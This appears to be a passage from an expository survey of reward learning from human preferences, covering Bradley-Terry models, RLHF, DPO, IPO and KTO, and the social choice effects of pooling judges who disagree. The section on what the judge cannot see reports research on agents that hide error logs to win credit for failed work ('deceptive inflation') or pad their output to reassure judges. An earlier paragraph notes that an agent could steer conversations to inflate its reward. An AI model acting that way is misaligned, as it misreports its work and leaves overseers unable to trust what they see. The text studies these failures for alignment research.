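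The two results are compatible, and rare actions help to explain why. Under a Boltzmann model with parameter 1, the inferred preference for tea is 0.85 if a person chooses it 70% of the time and 0.90 if they choose it 71% of the time. It is 6.2 at 99.8% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The second change in behaviour is one-tenth the size of the first, but it changes the inferred reward fourteen times as much. So a learner is most exposed to error when its conclusions depend on things people almost never do.

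### Learning biases, and learning from them

If assuming the wrong bias is harmful, one alternative is to learn people's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network planner to reproduce the behaviour of simulated people with systematic biases. Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's result, they had to add assumptions. In one version, the learner starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. In another, it first learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known.

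Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the errors from this approximation were much larger than the gain. They therefore recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the approximation errors may now be smaller, but added assumptions are still necessary.

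In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan studied what happens when the learner does know the bias. They simulated people with many kinds of irrationality by changing the equation that a rational planner solves. Treating these people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But when the learner had the right model of the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one.

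The example of Alice writing her paper shows how this is possible. Someone who doesn't discount, and slightly prefers to finish early, writes the paper on the first day if $R$ is above 1 and never writes it if $R$ is below 1, so a learner can only infer which side of 1 $R$ is on. A hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ writes it immediately if $R$ is above 3, on the last day if $R$ is between 2 and 3, and never if $R$ is below 2. Alice writes hers on the last day, so a learner with a correct model of her bias can infer that $R$ is between 2 and 3.

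The extra precision depends on knowing the size of the bias. In general, people who finish on the last day have an $R$ between $1 + k$ and $1 + 2k$. If Alice's $k$ is 0.5 but the learner assumes it is 1, the learner will be certain that her $R$ is between 2 and 3 when it is actually between 1.5 and 2.

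## What a loss on human comparisons measures

Choosing the better of two answers is also behaviour, so a learner needs a behavioural model to infer a reward from the choice. Nearly all methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. Under this model, the probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards.

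### From picks to scores

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to descale a kettle, and the assistant drafts two answers, A and B. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the standard derivation. A judge has a utility $u$ for each answer, adds random noise to each, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution of scale $\tau$, the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, so

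$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. Engineers set $\tau$ to 1 and fit a reward model $r$ by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the judge picked and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

If judges pick answer A over answer B 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. This number measures the difference in quality relative to the noise in the judges' choices. More hurried judges might pick A only 60% of the time, which would shrink the fitted difference to 0.41 even though the answers hadn't changed.

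Comparing answers to the same prompt also leaves their scores undetermined up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the usual training objective. So if an answer about a kettle scores 3 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 1, the kettle answer isn't necessarily better. This does no harm while users choose the prompts. But an agent whose answers influence what the user asks next could raise its score by steering the conversation towards prompts with high constants.

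The model makes a testable prediction. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats a third answer C 80% of the time, A should beat C 94% of the time, because the log-odds add. Dong and colleagues give a case where this fails. A group of judges who disagree with each other prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores can produce such a cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward.

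### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF uses the fitted reward to train a policy. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model that engineers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

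Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy has a simple form. Let

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

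For the kettle answers, training multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $4^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives A 80% of the time, as often as judges pick it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives A about a million times as often as B. This is like the choice between having the drinks machine serve tea on 70% of mornings or on all of them, and here $\beta$ determines the outcome. Engineers choose $\beta$, and they can't learn what it should be from the judges' picks.

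### DPO in four steps

DPO reaches the same policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$.
2. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$, which is impractical to compute, is the same for both and cancels.
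3. Put the difference into the Bradley-Terry model, which now gives the judges' preferences in terms of two policies.
4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fit it by maximum likelihood.

Let $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy in training than under the reference. The resulting loss is

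$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\beta\, r_\theta$ acts as an implicit reward. Training increases the probability of the answer the judge picked relative to the other answer, and gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

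The loss for a pair depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose A and B each start at 10%, and $\beta$ is 1. If A falls to 5% and B to 1.25%, A becomes four times as likely as B, and the loss on this pair is as low as it can be. The 13.75 percentage points that A and B lose go to answers that nobody compared with either of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites experiments in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers.

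### When RLHF and DPO part company

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy can represent any distribution over answers, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates the proof. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes others.

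Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the answer worth 1 always lowers the probability of the answer worth 2. Nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 1 and 0, and DPO fits them by increasing $\theta$. The figures below are for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data.

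| Policy | Answer worth 1 | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| After RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

DPO makes the best answer the least likely of the three and leaves the model worse than it started. RLHF avoids this because it first trains a reward model, which can score all three answers correctly even though the policy can't match those scores exactly. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO in general finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If most comparisons had been between the answers worth 1 and 2, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

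Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds adjustable numbers to the loss that absorb the part of the reward the policy can't express. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. It answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. This supports their diagnosis of DPO, but they compared AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so it doesn't show that RLHF would have done as well.

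RLHF isn't always the safer choice. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that either method can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited. Extra capacity in the reward model can also create problems. Dong and colleagues prove that distinguishing more answers reduces the information lost but produces more preference cycles, which no score can fit. On ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

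DPO's implicit reward also seems to transfer less well to new text than an explicit reward model does. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) attributes this to the implicit reward's reliance on the probabilities of particular tokens. Rewording an answer changes those probabilities even if the meaning stays the same, whereas an explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

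DPO and RLHF seem to have equivalent objectives even when the reference policy strongly favours worse answers, though Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue otherwise in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer, A, 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF raises A to 31%, and DPO's loss is lowest at the same 31%, so under either method the trained model still mostly gives B. Neither method guarantees that the preferred answer becomes the more likely one, and Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that would enforce this.

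### IPO and KTO

The kettle judges sometimes disagreed, but many datasets contain only one verdict per pair. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a unanimous record only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that unanimous verdicts can easily occur by chance. If judges prefer A 80% of the time, three verdicts will all favour A about half the time. The problem is smaller for RLHF in practice because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

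Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to a function inside the objective. Both RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of an answer being preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so an improvement from 99% to 99.3% counts for as much as one from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability itself. Its loss for a single verdict is

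$$\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

which is lowest at a fixed margin instead of at infinity. The table gives the increase in the log-odds of A over B that each loss aims for, with $\beta = 1$ for DPO and 0.25 for IPO so that they start at about the same place.

| Verdicts for A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
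| 100% | No limit | 2.00 |

IPO needs no theory of the judges' noise, but it assumes the goal is to maximise an answer's chance of beating a typical rival, so an answer's score depends on which rivals were in the data. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of the fixed margin as well. If judges prefer A to B, but the reference gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, a margin of 2 raises A to only 45%, so the loss reaches zero while the model still favours B.

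Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, and takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With $r_\theta$ defined as for DPO, the value of an example is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

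and the loss, as *MR-Align* (2025) writes it, is the average of $\lambda - v$, with the $\lambda$ that matches the label. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. The weights let engineers count bad answers more heavily than good ones, as people tend to do with losses. Because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, examples that the model already handles well have little effect on training, and so do examples that strongly contradict it. This protects against wrong labels but also means that the model may ignore rare, correct ones.

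The original paper, *KTO* (2024), reports that the method matched or beat methods that use pairs, and concludes that no single loss is best everywhere. However, the method models human psychology only loosely, because a person's reference point is whatever they expected, while $z_0$ depends only on how far the model has drifted in training. The good results are evidence that the shape of the curve is useful, but only weak evidence that it describes the people who gave the labels.

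### Judging the outcome or the decision

For robots and other agents that act over many steps, people often compare two short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done from where it started.

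Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 for reaching a door and −1 for every step. In one clip it starts far away and takes three steps straight towards the door without reaching it, for a total of −3 and a regret of zero. In another it starts one step from the door, wanders, and arrives on its third step. The total is 7, but it could have been 9, so the regret is 2. A judge who adds up rewards will choose the second clip, while a judge who looks at regret will choose the first.

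Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, which isn't always the case for preferences based on total reward.

A wrong assumption about how people judge clips changes the agent's behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2024) shows that if judges go by regret but the algorithm assumes total reward, the fitted scores measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. For the robot, that is 0 for a step towards the door and −2 for a step away from it. Adding 1.5 to every score leaves all comparisons between three-step clips unchanged, so an algorithm could just as well return 1.5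 and −0.5. A robot that maximises the total of these scores will pace back and forth forever, gaining 1 every two steps, because it would stop gaining once it reached the door. A robot that takes the highest-scoring step each time will go straight to the door.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2024), by Hejna and colleagues, builds the regret assumption into the loss. For a maximum-entropy agent, an action's value relative to the alternatives is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the policy. The method therefore scores each clip by how probable its actions are under the policy being trained, and adjusts that policy so that preferred clips score higher, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

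This dispute doesn't matter when a judge compares two complete answers to one prompt, because the best possible answer is the same for both, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. It becomes relevant to language models when they work as agents and judges compare parts of a longer task.

### What the judge cannot see

A judge can only compare what they believe happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when the judge sees part of the agent's behaviour and guesses the rest. If the algorithm assumes the judge saw everything, it trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

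In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software while a judge reads a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that a judge who sees a log without errors believes there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. An agent that fails and suppresses the error message gets credit for 0.9, while one that fails openly gets nothing. They call this deceptive inflation. Now suppose the agent can print a detailed log that proves success but wastes time worth 0.05. A success without the detailed log is worth 1 but gets credit for 0.9, while a success with it is worth 0.95 and gets credit for 0.95. The agent therefore learns to waste time reassuring the judge, which they call overjustification.

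More judges with the same view of the log wouldn't help. A designer who knows what the judges see and how they form beliefs can sometimes infer the true reward from their comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases several rewards remain possible even with unlimited comparisons, so the judges need to see more. Soares's operator, who wrongly believed that a friend was safely in hiding, would also need to see more.

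### Options that are neither better nor equal

A judge can also have all the relevant information and still find neither option better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student might lack a preference even if he knew exactly what would follow from each choice.

Philosophers use the small improvement test to distinguish this from indifference. If joining and staying were equal, a slightly better version of joining, such as one with a more useful posting, would be better than staying. If the student still has no preference, the options weren't equal. Wang calls them incommensurable, and argues that no single score can represent them, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

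The Bradley-Terry loss will produce scores anyway. Suppose a judge picks the better posting over the ordinary one 90% of the time, but picks each over staying only half the time. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores predict that the better posting will beat staying, and staying will beat the ordinary posting, 64% of the time each, although the judge expressed neither preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) lets judges declare a draw, but the model then treats a draw as a sign that the rewards are close, so the student's dilemma would still look like indifference.

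Keeping a separate score for each objective doesn't fully solve this. Wang points out that a list of the options that no alternative beats on every objective can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake scores higher on taste. The choice between them is easy, but both stay on the list, just as they would if it were hard. A minority of philosophers reply that hard choices only reflect ignorance of which option is better. If so, a single score could exist, but an evenly split judge would still give the learner no reason to be confident in it.

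### Preferences as a stand-in for values

According to Smart and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject three assumptions behind this approach: that preferences represent values adequately, that rationality consists of satisfying preferences, and that fitting AI to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. One objection is that preference data do not record the value behind each choice. Two judges may pick the same answer about a kettle, one because it is honest about the risk of acid burns and the other because it is polite. Their choices produce identical data, but they would disagree about an answer that was honest and rude. The critics want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated.

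One reply is that "preference" can cover everything a person cares about, including honesty, and Russell uses the word this broadly. This helps defend the concept, but the loss still receives only one bit per comparison. A more practical reply is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and that people who negotiate standards will also have to compare cases. That seems right, but it supports using comparisons as evidence about values, and leaves open whether an agent should maximise a score fitted to them.

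Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the comparisons but ask about one named value at a time. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway even though efficiency matters more to them. The method learns such scores and weights in two stages:

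1. For each value, experts say how much more one course of behaviour serves it than another. A neural network learns a score from these graded comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. The grades matter because the scores have to be on scales that can be added together.
2. Maximum entropy IRL then finds the weights that best explain what a particular person does.

The method was tested only on simulated agents, with comparisons computed from the true scores. In a firefighting task with two values, professionalism and saving lives at all costs, it recovered the weights to within about 0.002. On a map of Shanghai's roads with three values, it reproduced the agents' routes, and its comparisons of random pairs of routes were at least 95% accurate on average, but some of the learned weights were wrong. For an agent with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, the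 method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tended to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. If electric cars broke that link, the learned weights could send this agent on slower routes to save energy, which it doesn't value.

The named scores make it possible to find and correct such an error, which a single reward for "good routes" would hide. The method still assumes that everyone in the group means the same thing by each value. It also assumes that enough of one value always makes up for a loss of another, which Sartre's student would dispute.

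## Whose values are learned when people disagree

When two people pick different answers to the same question, one may have misread an answer, or they may want different things. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both cases as noise around a single reward. Preference datasets usually pool many people's choices, so fitting one reward to them requires some way of resolving disagreements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that this makes reward learning a form of voting, and they study it with social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision.

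### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there is "hidden context", a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or what instructions they followed.

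The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any option. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, so that the loss has a single minimum. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case without the penalty. Let $p(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the minimum, a tiny change to the reward of any option $y$ leaves the loss the same, which requires

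$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \succ z)\big]$$

The right side is the Borda count of $y$. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published a version of this equation in 1929.

### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The table counts how many people prefer each colour to each of the others.

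| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Suppose three of five people prefer blue to red and red to green, while the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. A majority prefers blue to each alternative, but red has the highest Borda count. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when red's reward is 0.31 above blue's and blue's is 1.24 above green's. These rewards predict that people will pick red over blue 58% of the time, when only 40% do. Red gets a higher reward than blue because a single set of rewards has to fit all three comparisons, and everyone prefers red to green while only three of the five prefer blue to green.

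Policy training can magnify even a small gap like 0.31. If the reference model gives red and blue equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, the best policy gives red about 450 times as often as blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. After RLHF, the model named red nearly every time. When they removed green from the options and trained again, it named blue nearly every time, although no one's preference between red and blue had changed.

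They consider this a failure, but red can be defended because all five people rank it first or second, while two put blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority likes and others dislike. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers.

The result also depends on which other options happen to be in the data, which is harder to defend. Suppose someone adds navy, which all five people rank just below blue. Blue now has 11 wins and red has 9, so blue comes first. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-copies in a dataset can change the learned reward. Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can correct for this, given a measure of how similar the answers are.

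Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so it would come first. But a vote of 51 to 49 then counts as much as a unanimous one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also cites evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent some social groups.

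### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rewards produce that ranking. Borda count meets the first condition but not the second.

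Real reward models can't give every answer an independent score, because they also have to score answers that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses fail both axioms in this case. Even when everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the best-fitting reward can score B higher.

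Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one judge. Suppose the judge cares about detail and safety, and gives safety twice the weight. Compared with a plain answer, a detailed answer has 1 more unit of detail, while a cautious answer has 0.1 units less detail and 0.1 units more safety. The judge therefore ranks the detailed answer first, the cautious one second and the plain one last.

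If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with a weight of about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on safety, which ranks the cautious answer below the plain one. The detailed answer appears in two of the three comparisons and differs from the other answers by much more than they differ from each other. Most of the possible reduction in loss comes from detail, so the fit puts nearly all of the limited weight there.

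Learning from a single judge causes no problem when the weights have no limit. When several judges disagree, any confident prediction is badly wrong about at least one of them, so large weights increase the training loss and the disagreement itself limits the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to written principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, by treating each principle as a voter. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can then get the higher reward.

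Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, if the network's parameters have a suitable finite bound. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers. They built the datasets in these proofs to cause the failure, so the theorems rule out a guarantee of Pareto optimality but don't show how often real reward models violate it.

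Better data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it holds if the differences between compared answers point evenly in all directions and have the same length. Engineers can rescale the lengths, but covering all directions evenly may require collecting many more comparisons. Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If two camps split 51% to 49%, majority consistency requires the reward to match the larger camp exactly, and to switch completely when a few people change sides.

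Other researchers replace the loss. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on majority contests, that never overrides a unanimous preference and meets both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the axioms as constraints in a linear program, so that any solution satisfies them. Replacing the loss requires engineers to give up the standard way of training reward models.

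Dong and colleagues, who studied how finely a reward model should distinguish answers, give an exact formula for the loss that disagreement leaves behind. For each pair of answers, let $\bar p$ be the share of people who prefer the first, $\tilde p$ the same share averaged over all answers that the model can't tell apart, and $\hat p$ the prediction from the rewards. The loss above the lowest possible level is

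$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]$$

The group described earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If a model represents A and C identically, A's win over B and C's loss to B average to an even split. The first term is 0.057 per comparison and the second is zero. For a model that distinguishes all three answers, the first term is zero, but no scores can reproduce the cycle, so the second term is 0.057. In this example, a richer representation only moves the loss from one term to the other. Dong and colleagues also prove that training the representation and the reward together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance between the two terms.

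### How much people can lose on average

Votes measure how many people prefer an option but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%, including it raises average utility by 1.2. But four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF trains the assistant to do so.

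Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. Borda count gives the right order if disagreement has the same distribution for every option. Otherwise, it tends to give too little weight to strong preferences. They point out that this is sometimes good, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

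Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could get as little as a fifth of what was possible. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. This $\beta$ is the Boltzmann parameter, so a higher value means less noisy choices (it isn't the weight on the KL penalty). If the policy doesn't have to stay near a reference model, they prove that the distortion of Borda count, and so of RLHF, is at most

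$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against other policies in direct comparisons, has a distortion equal to the expression inside the brackets. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each person supplies only one comparison.

| Method | Distortion at $\beta = 2$ | Distortion at $\beta = 10$ | If the policy must stay near a reference model |
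|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most 1.72 | At most 25.0 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without limit |
| Nash learning | 1.31 | 5.00 | The same bound holds |

The figure of 25 is an upper bound, so the true worst case for RLHF may be lower. Gölz and colleagues prove only that it is always worse than the worst case for Nash learning, and that it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

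Noisier choices give better guarantees because they show how strong a preference is. When there is little noise (high $\beta$), people choose their favourite almost every time, whether their preference is strong or weak.

An example based on their proof shows that comparisons can hide a large difference in average utility. Let $\beta$ be 10, and suppose 4.8% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special answer a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.01. The special answer then wins half of its comparisons, because the small group nearly always picks it and the large group picks it slightly less than half the time. Its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer. But every pair in the data is split evenly, so a learner cannot tell which answer is special.

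RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 10, and 3 people in 10,000 give answer B a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The rest give A 0.1, B 0 and C 1. Suppose also that C appears in the data 10,000 times as often as A or B, so nearly all comparisons of A or B are against C, which almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because B's few supporters almost always choose it over C. The fitted reward therefore puts B above A. If the reference model almost never gives C, the policy can only choose between A and B. RLHF then chooses B, with an average utility of 0.0003, over A, with an average of 0.1.

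This example works only if the answers people compared differ greatly from the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also note that public leaderboards of language models, such as Chatbot Arena, fit the same Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different needs, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

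### Lotteries instead of scores

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning follows a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each option. One lottery beats another if, when an option is drawn from each, more people on average prefer the first lottery's option than prefer the second's. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. In the five-person example, it always picks blue, because blue beats each rival by one vote.

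The rule also handles cycles. If three people rank the colours red-blue-green, green-red-blue and blue-green-red, the maximal lottery picks each colour a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma to follow maximal lotteries. It produced blue in the five-person example, whether or not green was an option, and produced each colour about equally often in the cycle. The model they trained with RLHF on the same cycle always produced a single colour, in this case green.

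Researchers use the term preference collapse for cases where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one option although people are divided. The three colours have equal Borda counts, but random variation in the data and training leaves one with a slightly higher reward, and policy optimisation magnifies the difference. A stronger KL penalty would limit the collapse, but the resulting mixture would depend more on the reference model's output probabilities than on people's preferences.

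Maximal lotteries prevent collapse only when there is no majority winner. If 51% of people prefer blue to every other colour, the lottery gives blue every time, just as it would leave out the Pell Grant. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a method with an adjustable balance between choosing the majority winner and representing groups in proportion to their size. In the five-person example, a fully proportional policy would name blue 60% of the time and red 40%. That seems reasonable for a question about favourite colours, but few people would want an assistant to give dangerous advice 5% of the time because 5% of judges preferred it.

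### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping a single model but having it output a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when a judge picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that judges disagree about the answer for reasons the model can't see. More data wouldn't necessarily narrow it, because it represents disagreement between judges and not uncertainty from having too few of them.

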